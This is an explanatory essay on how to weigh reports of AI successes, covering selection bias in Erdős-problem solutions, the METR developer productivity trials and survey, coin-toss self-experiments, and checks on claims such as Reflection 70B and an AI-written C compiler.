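Mathematicians have unusually good records of attempts to solve problems with AI. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists them on a website that attracts many AI users. In early 2026, one of these users solved problem 281 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The mathematician Terence Tao called this perhaps the clearest case yet of an AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

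At about the same time, Tao (2026) warned against estimating success rates from such news. He wrote that people who try an AI tool on an open problem and fail have little reason to say so, and that reports of failure spread less. He recommended a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven record failures as well as successes. The success rate recorded there was only one or two percent. With more than 600 problems open, that is still at least 6 to 12 solutions, and each can make a headline.

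The choice of task also matters. Tao noticed that solutions tended to be simpler when AI had done more of the work. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports that he considers this partly a selection effect. AI working alone can get through a long list of obscure problems, and many obscure problems have straightforward solutions.

Bloom and Tom Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, later ran a test that fixed the tasks and the number of attempts beforehand (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Bloom picked 68 open conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Five AI models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. An attempt succeeded only if the model proved or disproved the conjecture in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and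 the other four models solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then let Astra try again, often with a larger budget. After further attempts it had solved five conjectures, two of them in only one of three attempts. The total cost was more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for Astra's original run. An announcement that listed only the five solutions would have been true and very impressive. One of them disproved a conjecture from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. But readers would not have learned that 63 conjectures remained unsolved, or that Astra had completed 172 attempts at 56 of those without solving any.

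The fixed list also made it possible to tell whether successes came from better models or from more attempts. Astra solved one of the conjectures in all six of its attempts and another in all four, spending no more than $300 each time. If the other models had been equally capable, they would have been very unlikely to all miss both. This is good evidence that capability has grown, and a rising number of success stories could not have provided it.

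Even when a study publishes a denominator, readers need to know what the study counted. In a study of 700 Erdős problems, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia solved four open ones on its own, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). That is a rate of 0.6%. Another count gives 13 out of 700, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this is not a success rate for proofs. The 13 include solutions that the search found in existing literature, and Bloom's database listed the 700 as open without independent confirmation.

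Scientific papers have a similar bias. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) reviewed research on using machine learning to solve equations that describe fluids. It found signs that researchers leave many negative results unpublished or report them as positive.

### What people share

Small differences in a post's appeal can make a large difference to its reach. *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys* compared survey participants' willingness to share 68 headlines with the number of times Twitter users had shared each one. If 17 percentage points more of the participants said they would share a headline, it had on average ten times as many shares on Twitter. This is a correlation for political news, and the figure may be different for stories about AI, but if something similar holds, a slightly more exciting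 testimonial will reach far more people.

Strong emotion is one source of appeal. *Online propagation of emotions* cites a study by Berger and Milkman, who found that readers were more likely to email New York Times articles that aroused strong emotions, which can be pleasant, like excitement, or unpleasant, like fear. Shumer's essay combined excitement about what AI can do with frightening claims about readers' jobs. A post about saving twenty minutes on a spreadsheet is neither exciting nor frightening, although it may be closer to most people's experience.

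Demonstrations also have the advantage of often being videos. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) found that, among misleading posts, those with video got about 46% more reposts than those without media, and those with images got about 30% more. The less believable of these posts also got more likes and views. Honest posts may behave differently, but these figures suggest that a claim can spread even when it is hard to believe.

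In *The Psychology of Virality*, Rathje and Van Bavel (2025) review the research and conclude that widely shared content is often not widely liked. The number of views on Shumer's essay therefore shows that it caught people's attention, but not how many found it convincing.

Journalists also select which reports reach the public. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) notes that they often build articles around individual stories to engage readers. Besides the version in Fortune, Shumer's essay got coverage in Inc., according to the Substack post *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*.

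A reader who sees the essay in four places has still read only one testimonial, and counting the repeats as new evidence can cause a large error. The manager who wondered whether an agent could move her company's database raised her estimate from 20% to 80% after one success, which multiplied her odds by 16. If she read about that success in two newspapers and counted it twice, she would multiply her odds by 16 again and arrive at 64 to 1, or about 98%.

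### Why stories outlast statistics

Readers who see both a striking story and the success rate behind it may remember only the story. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2022) tested this with 985 participants. They guessed how likely it was that a randomly chosen review of each of several invented products was positive, and more accurate guesses gave them a better chance of winning $30. For one product, they read a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they learned about a single review and the experience behind it, such as that of Justin, whose fish looked stale and whose waiter was rude. For a third, they got no further information.

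At first the statistics had slightly more influence, moving guesses by an average of 20.6 percentage points from the starting point of 50%, compared with 18.3 for the stories. A day later, the statistics moved guesses by only 5.6 points and the stories by 12.3. When participants described what they remembered, 61% correctly recalled that they had read a story and whether it was positive or negative, while only 27% recalled the equivalent for statistics. If someone reads on one day both that AI solved Erdős problem 281 and that it fails on about 98% of open Erdős problems, they may remember mainly the success the next day.

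Later corrections help, but they may not fully undo a first impression. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) showed 1,500 participants one analyst's verdict on each of four invented companies, and attached a story to two of the verdicts. Every participant then learned that two of the verdicts, one with a story and one without, had been about other companies. Even so, the verdict without a story still moved beliefs by about 1 percentage point, and the one with a story moved them by 4.2. These effects are small, and the difference disappeared when the stories were neutral in tone. But they suggest that people who saw Dogan's first post may have kept some of their original impression after she explained that the result was a toy version.

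*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers and found that anecdotes persuade people more than statistics when emotional engagement is high, as with a severe threat or something that affects the reader personally, while statistics are more persuasive when engagement is low. Warnings that AI will take the reader's own job are a high-engagement topic.

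### Who gains from a claim

Many people who publish stories about AI stand to gain from them. Olson points out that the people who spread the most viral claims will probably benefit the most. A programmer with nothing to sell can still gain followers or a better job. Critics have interests too, since some have newsletters to fill or a reputation for seeing through hype, and some work in professions that AI might replace. Readers can check both critics' and enthusiasts' predictions against events. In *The Edge of Mathematics*, an Atlantic interview with Wong, Tao described a large crowd who badly want AI success stories and an "equal and opposite" crowd who want to dismiss all progress.

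Discovering such an interest weakens a report as evidence but doesn't refute it, as people often assume it does. Suppose a man who sells an AI tool has a 90% chance of posting a glowing testimonial if the tool works well and a 60% chance if it works badly. His testimonial has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so it should raise a reader's estimate that the tool works well from 50% to 60%. If he would post it regardless, the ratio is 1 and the reader should ignore it. The testimonial would count against the tool only if sellers praised bad tools more often than good ones, which is hard to believe. Learning about his interest should therefore move the reader back towards her estimate from before she read the testimonial, but not below it.

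By the same reasoning, a statement that goes against its author's known views deserves extra weight. Bloom had publicly criticised using his website's problems to measure AI progress, because they vary widely in difficulty and many had received little attention. But in his paper with Adamczewski, he describes AI's solutions to three famous problems on the site as a "watershed moment". He would be unlikely to write that if the solutions were minor.

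### Viral failures

People choose whether to report failures, just as they do with successes, so posts can make a system look better or worse than it is. Suppose 1,000 people try a system on a difficult task and 200 succeed. If 10% of the successful users post about it but only 1% of the others do, readers see 20 successes and 8 failures. The success rate among posts is 71%, while the real rate is 20%.

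The bias can go the other way for a system that people already expect to work. Suppose an agent completes 950 of 1,000 ordinary jobs. Hardly anybody posts about an ordinary job that went as expected, so perhaps one in 1,000 satisfied users posts, compared with one in ten of the 50 disappointed users. Readers would then see about one success and five failures, and might conclude that the agent fails more than 80% of the time, when its failure rate is 5%.

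Viral failures can become more common while a system improves. If its failure rate halves but people use it ten times as much, there will be five times as many failures to post about. To tell whether failures like the one Kelsey Piper described are becoming more likely, a reader would need to know how many similar jobs such agents do.

Research on news suggests that readers also help spread reports of bad outcomes. Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024), in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, analysed 95,282 articles from four British and American news sites, along with 579 million posts on Facebook and Twitter. After allowing for other features of the articles, they found that users shared negative ones 1.91 times as much. Negative articles got 98% more shares on Facebook and 34% more on Twitter.

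Earlier studies had disagreed about this. One Dutch study found that positive articles did better, and positive articles in the New York Times were more likely to reach its list of most emailed stories. The type of bad news may also matter. In the sharing experiment in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, participants shared negative material more than neutral material, but they didn't share threatening material significantly more. None of this research measured how AI failures spread, but it does give readers a reason not to assume that the stories they see are always too favourable to AI. Discounting every success story on that assumption would also bias their judgement.

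### Better ways to collect experiences

The easiest remedy is to ask how many times the author tried, on which tasks, and what happened the other times. Tao's criticisms of AI results in mathematics, which Adamczewski and Bloom list, suggest also asking what the attempts cost, how much a human expert helped, and whether the answer already existed somewhere. If an author can't or won't say, a reader can at least consider how many attempts would have made the result unremarkable. If a system succeeds once in 10,000 tries on average, and 10,000 users each try it once, at least one success is more likely than not.

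Even when authors are asked, chance events online still determine which authors those are. An employer who wants to know about typical experience can choose people at random instead. If 2,000 of her employees use AI, she could draw 100 names and ask each person about their most recent task with it, whatever the result. If 12 of them report a large saving, the 95% confidence interval for the share among all 2,000 is roughly 7% to 20%. Twelve volunteers with favourite stories would tell her much less, because they might be the only people with a large saving, or 0.6% of the 2,000.

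The people she selects also have to answer. If only 40 reply, they may be the 40 with the strongest opinions. Randomised trials can have a similar problem, for example when developers who rely on AI refuse to join because they might have to work without it.

One way to measure change is to survey the same people at regular intervals, so that new users elsewhere can't increase the number of successes. But these people get better at using AI, so some of the improvement may come from their skill and not from the model. Another way is to keep the tasks fixed, as Adamczewski and Bloom did. The solutions may then enter the training data of later models, so Adamczewski and Bloom suggest leaving those problems out of later comparisons.

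It also helps to collect statements before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers do this by registering their plans. Graeber and colleagues recorded their hypotheses, sample sizes and rules for excluding participants in advance, so that they couldn't adjust them to suit the results. An employee can do the same on a small scale. Before she gives an agent a task, she can email a colleague to say what the task is, how long she thinks it would take by hand and what would count as success. Afterwards she reports the result, good or bad. Her time estimate may still be wrong, but she can't change it later, and her colleague will know about the attempt even if it fails.

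## Can people tell how much AI speeds them up?

Most claims that AI saved time, including the one made by Shumer's imagined employee, depend on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. An employer can avoid selection bias by asking randomly chosen staff, but that doesn't help if most of them guess wrong in the same direction.

In the METR trial that Parmy Olson cited in reply to Shumer, developers worked more slowly with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them faster.

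### METR's trial of early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers of open-source software, which anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects were large, averaging more than 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

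Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any that looked longer than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. After that, the equivalent of a coin toss decided whether they could use AI on the task. If so, they could use any AI tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer asked for afterwards.

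The developers described their tasks before the toss, so AI could not change what counted as a task. Several earlier studies without this safeguard found gains by counting lines of code or submitted changes, but AI can write longer code that does the same thing, and a developer can split one change into three. Other studies fixed the task but used an artificial one. The best known reported a 56% speed-up in writing a very basic web server.

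The developers in METR's study completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average, partly because random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in that group. Becker and colleagues used the developers' forecasts to adjust for difficulty and estimated a slowdown of 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had also asked outside experts to predict the result.

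| Whose figure | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, predicting | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts, predicting | 38% less |
| The developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| The developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The developers' final estimate was therefore wrong by about 40 percentage points. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast (1 divided by 0.80), but the measured figure was 0.84. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the tasks took 2% longer with AI, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

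The programmers' forecasts correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without (1 would be a perfect correlation). They could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged the difference that AI made. A programmer with decades of experience who estimates her work well can therefore still publicly report that AI sped her up when it slowed her down.

### Why they were slower and felt faster

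METR's staff labelled what developers were doing in the screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking the output, and doing nothing visible on screen.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they kept using it when it didn't help. They already knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and complicated. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. It also lacked unwritten knowledge, for example that a strange-looking line had to stay because older software depended on it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the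 result away and wrote the code himself. Another was using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time and thought AI had saved him three hours. His experience fits the data, which showed a greater slowdown on tasks that developers knew well.

METR's data give some evidence against the common objection that the developers hadn't learned to use the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but they were slowed down about as much as the others, and METR found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. These comparisons rely on small groups, so they don't rule out inexperience as an explanation.

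One participant, Domenic Denicola, wrote about taking part in the trial. He maintains jsdom, a program that imitates much of a web browser. Over several weekends in March and April 2025 he completed 19 tasks, nine with AI and ten without. The agents kept breaking the project's conventions, even with many examples in neighbouring folders. Google's Gemini kept adding a constant that is not in the web standard, with a made-up value of 16. Denicola doubts that inexperience explains much, because he found the agent easy to learn.

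He also explains why working with AI felt fast even though it was slower. He made a game of getting the agent to write dozens of similar tests with as little help as possible, and he enjoyed this more than typing them himself. "But I don't think it was faster," he writes. When he reread the reports he had written after each task, he noticed how much time had gone on stumbles, whereas on the tasks without AI he had just sat down and coded.

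Denicola concluded that his own tasks could not show how AI affected his speed, and that readers should trust the average over all 246 tasks. With AI, making a test suite run faster took him 4 hours and 7 minutes instead of the 30 minutes he expected, and writing a batch of tests took 4 hours and 20 minutes instead of one hour. A sceptic could cite these two tasks as evidence that AI slowed him down, but both might have run far over his estimates without it too. One of his tasks without AI also took longer than expected, at 90 minutes instead of 60.

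That average applies to experts working on large, familiar projects with the tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues say they have no evidence that AI slows down most developers, and that their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects. Shumer's app and Jaana Dogan's toy version were both new projects, so the trial doesn't contradict either person's account. But it does cast doubt on any estimate of time saved that rests on the user's impression.

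### The repeat trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), which describes the data as unreliable. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. With AI, tasks took the ten returning developers 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the 47 new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. This means the two groups worked about 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast with AI, but both intervals include zero, so neither result shows by itself that AI saved time.

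Some people posted that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026) corrected them in *METR's developer productivity research*, pointing out that METR had said the data was too compromised to give a reliable result.

The main difficulty was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said he avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Suppose his list contains one such job and nine others that take two hours either way. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a speed uplift of 1.9. If he withholds the big job, the other nine take 18 hours with or without AI, and the trial records an uplift of 1.

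This is why METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. The reasoning is plausible, but it relies partly on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with most, and the 20 hours is the kind of guess that proved unreliable in the first trial. If the job would really have taken him six hours by hand, the uplift for the whole list is only 1.2. So the missing tasks probably made AI look less useful than it was, by an unknown amount.

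METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made the problem worse because developers gave up less money by refusing to work without AI. Some also left tasks unfinished when they were assigned to do them without AI, and one completed none of his no-AI tasks. If people abandon the longest tasks in the no-AI group, the average time for the remaining ones falls, which again makes AI look less helpful than it is.

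Time was also hard to record, because by late 2025 developers could start an agent on one task and work on another while they waited. If a developer has two agents working for an hour on separate tasks and logs an hour for each, she records two hours when she spent one. If she logs only the minutes she spent typing instructions, she leaves out the time she spent waiting or half-watching. Denicola thought running several agents at once was the best hope for real gains, and the first trial had not tested it because he and the others mostly worked on one task at a time.

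Based on its interviews, METR believed that developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. Its plans for better study designs included higher pay, shorter and more intensive experiments, and giving everyone the same task.

METR tried the last of these in a pilot published in November 2026, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, the newer Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning (further training of an existing AI model) run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

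Nobody in the pilot had to give up AI, so participants had less reason to refuse. But because the pilot compared two models, it cannot show how much faster either makes people than working without AI. It also covers a single task, chosen because faster code is easy to measure. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a running list of its less formal studies, contained no newer trial with a no-AI group.

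### Doing more tasks and delivering more value

Both of METR's developer trials timed tasks that developers had chosen before they knew whether they could use AI. In everyday work, people with AI start doing different tasks, so the speed uplift depends on which tasks you time. Value uplift avoids this problem. It is the value of the work a person delivers with AI divided by the value of what they would deliver without it.

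An example from METR (2026) shows how the two can differ. An engineer works eight hours a day. Before AI, she writes four documents and four pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review), each taking an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. She still spends four hours on each kind of work, so she now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

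Her old day's work took eight hours by hand and would take six with AI, a speed uplift of 1.33. Her new day's work takes eight hours with AI and would take 12 by hand, a speed uplift of 1.5. To find the value uplift, METR assumes that she needs a balance of both kinds of work:

value = √(documents × pull requests)

Her old day is worth √(4 × 4) = 4, and her new day is worth √(4 × 8) = 5.66. The value uplift is 5.66 / 4 = 1.41, which lies between the two speed figures.

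1.5 is too high because, without AI, she would never spend 12 hours producing four documents and eight pull requests. She could create the same value with 5.66 of each in 11.3 hours, and dividing that by her eight hours gives 1.41 again. 1.33 is too low because it ignores that she can do more of the work AI speeds up. The gap between the two figures grows as AI gets faster. If a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, the speed uplift is 1.67 on the old work and 3 on the new work, and the value uplift is 2.24.

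In testimonials, people nearly always estimate how long the work they did with AI would have taken without it. That work may include tasks they would not otherwise have done, so testimonials can exaggerate the benefit even if every duration in them is correct.

The exaggeration is greatest for tasks that people take up only because AI has made them cheap. METR calls these Cadillac tasks. Its survey report gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website. She spends four hours of a 40-hour week on it, and by hand it would have taken 30 times as long. If AI doesn't affect the rest of her work, her speed uplift is

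0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

Suppose the website is worth 15% of what she used to deliver in a week, and the four hours it took reduced her other work by 10%. Her value uplift is 0.90 + 0.15 = 1.05. She can truthfully report that she worked almost four times as fast, while her department got 5% more value from her.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the mathematics for someone who divides her time to produce as much value as possible. METR adds that she must also know how much AI speeds up each task, which the developers in its first trial did not know. Someone who overrates AI may spend her time on work where it helps little, and the value uplift may then not lie between the two speed figures.

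### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers. The results, published in May, showed a median self-reported speedup from AI of 3x. METR also asked about value in three different ways, and the median increases ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

The Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* reproduces the three questions. The first is how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them. The second is how many months the respondent would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The third is what fraction of their current value they could deliver if AI became unavailable. Someone who answers "two months" to the second should answer "half" to the third, but METR found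 a noticeable discrepancy between the two sets of answers. People evidently find these quantities hard to estimate, even when an interviewer defines them carefully.

Respondents put their median value uplift at 1.3 for March 2025, in retrospect, and 2 for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what developers in METR's 2025 trial had forecast, a 24% time saving, which is an uplift of 1.32. Those developers were in fact slower with AI. The survey covered different people doing different work, so its figure could still be right, but it agrees with what the trial's developers believed rather than with their measured speed.

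The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, although the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. METR suspects that people who had unusual views on AI, or had thought a lot about it, were more likely to finish. It paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each, which may have attracted some people with weaker opinions about AI.

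METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of AI's value of any group in the survey. METR leans towards the explanation that knowing about the 2025 trial made them more accurate, but it may instead have made them too cautious, or AI may suit their work less well.

Seven respondents claimed a value uplift of at least 10x on two or more of the questions, so METR examined their answers more closely. Two had done public work with AI that METR could look at, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two more described abilities that METR doubted current agents had. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as higher speed or quantity than as ten times the value. The other two gave too little detail to judge.

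Another way to find out how much people value AI is to ask what they would give up for it. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence of a large benefit, partly because employers receive most of the value of what employees produce. The question was also hypothetical.

Such self-reports can't be reliably corrected using the error from the 2025 trial, because more than one correction fits its results. Developers in the trial believed that tasks took 80% of the normal time with AI, when they actually took 119%. That error can be treated as a difference of 39 percentage points or as a ratio of about 1.5. In the survey, a reported speed uplift of 3 means that work takes 33% of the time it would take without AI. Adding 39 points gives 72%, an uplift of 1.4, while multiplying by 1.5 gives 50%, an uplift of 2. Either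 correction may be wrong for people with a year's more practice and better tools. According to METR, its 2025 trial is the only study that has compared beliefs with experimental results for the same people and the same measure.

### Estimates that don't rely on memory

Researchers can also estimate the speedup from records of what people did with AI. Amy Deng, in a note for METR (2026), examined 5,305 transcripts of work with Claude Code by seven METR staff in January 2026. An AI model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. Deng divided this estimate by the time the staff member spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed something. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

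When Deng asked several of the staff for their own estimates, all of them gave lower figures than her method did, the opposite of what happened in the trial. This doesn't mean that they underestimated AI, because Deng's figures also depend on a guess. A model estimated how long the work would have taken by hand, which nobody had done, and it usually gave longer times than humans did. She checked the model against only 34 human estimates, and it was typically off by a factor of two or three.

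She regards her results as a soft upper limit on the real gain, largely because of Cadillac tasks. In a sample of eight pull requests by one colleague, about three and a half were work he would not have done without AI. They made up 47% of the time that AI had supposedly saved him. The figures also leave out everything people did without Claude Code. Someone who codes with it for four hours at an uplift of 4, then spends four hours in meetings, has an overall uplift of (16 + 4) ÷ 8 = 2.5. The research organisation Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own estimates for OpenAI's Codex. Without AI, engineers would have built less or built something else, so reproducing their output by hand would take more time than they saved.

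Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started instead from the amount of code people produced. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so eight times the code isn't eight times the research. Kwa's simplest model is

researcher uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding)

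If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. When Kwa varied how easily code and other work can replace each other, the uplift stayed between about 2.75 and 2.91.

The result depends much more on what the extra code is worth. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines to a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the real increase is 4.4-fold, and Kwa's more detailed model gives an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. Some of the code may also be barely useful, such as a web page for viewing a project's task list that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

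Kwa thinks that wordiness is only part of the story. Code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to eight times by mid-2026, and AI was already writing most of it at the start of that period. His best estimate is about 2.5, although he says that others at METR disagree with him. Anthropic's own staff reported a median uplift of 4 in their output in March 2026. His estimate is well below that, but it would still be a very large gain. (Forecasters use figures like these to predict how quickly AI research will accelerate, which raises further questions.)

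### How to test yourself with a coin

One person can run a small version of METR's trial at almost no cost:

1. List tasks that need doing whether or not AI is available.
2. Estimate how long each would take by hand.
3. Toss a coin for each task to decide whether to use AI.
4. Record the time it takes, including writing prompts, waiting and checking.
5. Two weeks later, add any time spent on repairs.
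6. Divide each total by its estimate, and compare the two groups.

The order of the second and third steps is essential. Shore (2026) warns in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* that software teams' estimates are nearly always too optimistic, so missing an estimate doesn't prove that a team is slow. Such optimism does little harm in a coin-toss test. If an analyst always expects jobs to take half as long as they do, both groups will overrun by the same factor and the comparison will be fair, unless she makes or changes an estimate after seeing the coin.

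Here are six invented tasks, with times in minutes:

| Task | Estimate | Method | Time taken | Repairs | Total ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean survey data | 60 | AI | 30 | 15 | 0.75 |
| Write monthly report | 120 | AI | 70 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Fix a spreadsheet formula | 20 | AI | 25 | 5 | 1.50 |
| Summarise a contract | 90 | By hand | 90 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Make a set of charts | 40 | By hand | 50 | 10 | 1.50 |
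| Draft a funding request | 60 | By hand | 60 | 0 | 1.00 |

The geometric mean is the right average for ratios because a job that takes twice its estimate and one that takes half cancel out. For three tasks, it is the cube root of the three ratios multiplied together. That gives 0.94 with AI and 1.14 by hand, and dividing the second by the first gives a speed uplift of 1.21. If the analyst had stopped her clock when the work looked finished, leaving out the repairs, she would have reported an uplift of 1.51, a gain of 51% instead of 21%.

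At least two programmers have published tests of this kind. Mike Judge had recently told someone that AI was making him only about 25% faster, and was disappointed that it wasn't more. He then read METR's first study and had doubts (Judge 2025, *Where's the Shovelware?*). For six weeks he estimated each task, tossed a coin and recorded his start and end times, according to his description quoted in Kling's *AI and Software Productivity*. AI slowed him down by a median of 21% (Mason 2025, *Where’s the Shovelware?*). The difference was not statistically significant, and he calculated that he would need another four months of data to learn whether AI was helping or hurting. He was sure, though, that it was not doubling his speed.

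The second programmer, who is developing a coding agent called Duende, tossed a coin to decide whether to use AI on each of 52 tasks between October 2025 and March 2026. *Agentic coding* (2026) reports that the 27 tasks with AI took a geometric mean of 1.34 times their estimates and the 25 without it took 1.08 times theirs, so AI made the work about 24% slower. The post's summary puts the overrun without AI at only 1%, which would make the difference larger. He reviewed all of the AI's code and often reworked large parts of it. He also used Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller, cheaper models, so his result is weak evidence about the systems that impressed Shumer.

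The difference between the two groups could also be due to chance. Their ordinary averages differ by 0.33, with a standard error (a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance) of about 0.29. Statisticians normally take a difference seriously only if it is at least about twice its standard error.

These tests are inconclusive because task times vary so much. Suppose about two-thirds of someone's tasks take between half and twice the typical time for tasks with the same estimate. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, she would need 32 tasks if AI doubles her speed and about 300 if it makes her 25% faster. One person can therefore check a claim of a large gain within a few weeks, but to check a small one she would have to pool results with colleagues.

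Before starting, she should commit to finishing every task on the list, including any she would hate to do by hand. Otherwise she will repeat the problem that spoiled METR's second trial. Even then, she will know which method she is using and may try harder with the one she prefers. A colleague who doesn't know how she did each task can at least judge whether the quality is the same.

If she runs several agents at once, she can toss the coin once per day instead of once per task. Each day she works through the same list in order of priority, and in the evening she adds up the estimates for everything she finished. If she completes 12 estimated hours of work on a typical AI day and eight on a typical day without it, her speed uplift is 1.5. She doesn't have to record how she split her attention between tasks, but she will need many days, since each one now counts as a single observation. Sticking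 to the list also keeps Cadillac tasks out of the results, because everything on it was worth doing before she knew the result of the toss.

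## What happens when others check a striking result?

A coin toss can show a worker how much AI speeds her up, but everyone else still has to take her word for it. Claims about a finished thing, such as a program or a research paper, need less trust, because other people can examine it. They can do so in four ways:

- They can inspect the product, by running the program or reading the paper. This shows whether it exists and does what its maker claims, but not how many attempts failed first or how much a person helped.
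- They can read the logs, which record what the AI did step by step. Logs can reveal human help, borrowed parts and shortcuts that nobody would notice in the finished product.
- They can rerun the same set-up, giving the same model the same task and tools, to see whether the first success was a fluke.
- They can try a new task, to see whether the ability extends beyond the case its author picked.

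Products and logs don't change, so people can still check them years later. Rerunning the task is harder, because AI companies often replace their models within months, and the same model with the same instructions can succeed one day and fail the next. If a system succeeds half the time, two reruns will both fail a quarter of the time, so two failures are only weak evidence against the original report. A success with a newer model doesn't confirm the report either, since the older model may not have been able to do the task. Results on new tasks are also hard to interpret, because those tasks may be harder or easier than the original.

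### A score that nobody else could reproduce

In 2024, Matt Shumer announced Reflection 70B, a modified version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1-70B that was supposed to notice and correct its own mistakes. In his example, the model first answers that Venus is the planet closest to the sun, then corrects itself to Mercury. Shumer published benchmark results and called it the world's top open-source model, according to VentureBeat. He also released its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Decoder reported that his company had used a software tool to check for overlap between the model and the test questions.

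Other people ran their own tests and got different results, and some accused Shumer of fraud. According to IBM, he apologised five days after making his claims and wrote that he had got ahead of himself. He also promised a review with the founder of Glaive, the start-up that had supplied training data for the model.

Rerunning the test works well for a claim like this, because anybody can run the same weights on the same questions. A mismatch shows that people shouldn't rely on the published score, but it doesn't show what went wrong, since a faulty upload, a scoring mistake or an invented number could each produce it.

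Shumer's claim failed within days because he had released enough for others to test it. Nobody else can run the unnamed app in his 2026 essay, so his account of it can't be refuted in this way. The lack of a refutation is therefore hardly any evidence that the account is accurate.

### A compiler for $20,000

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions that a processor can carry out. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler can build a working version of the Linux operating system for three families of processor, and it passes 99% of the checks in most of the standard test suites he tried.

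Carlini released the code and listed its faults. The compiler relies on GCC, a widely used compiler written by people, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Its own versions of the last two tools used in compiling were still buggy, so his demonstration video used GCC's. The programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that already worked.

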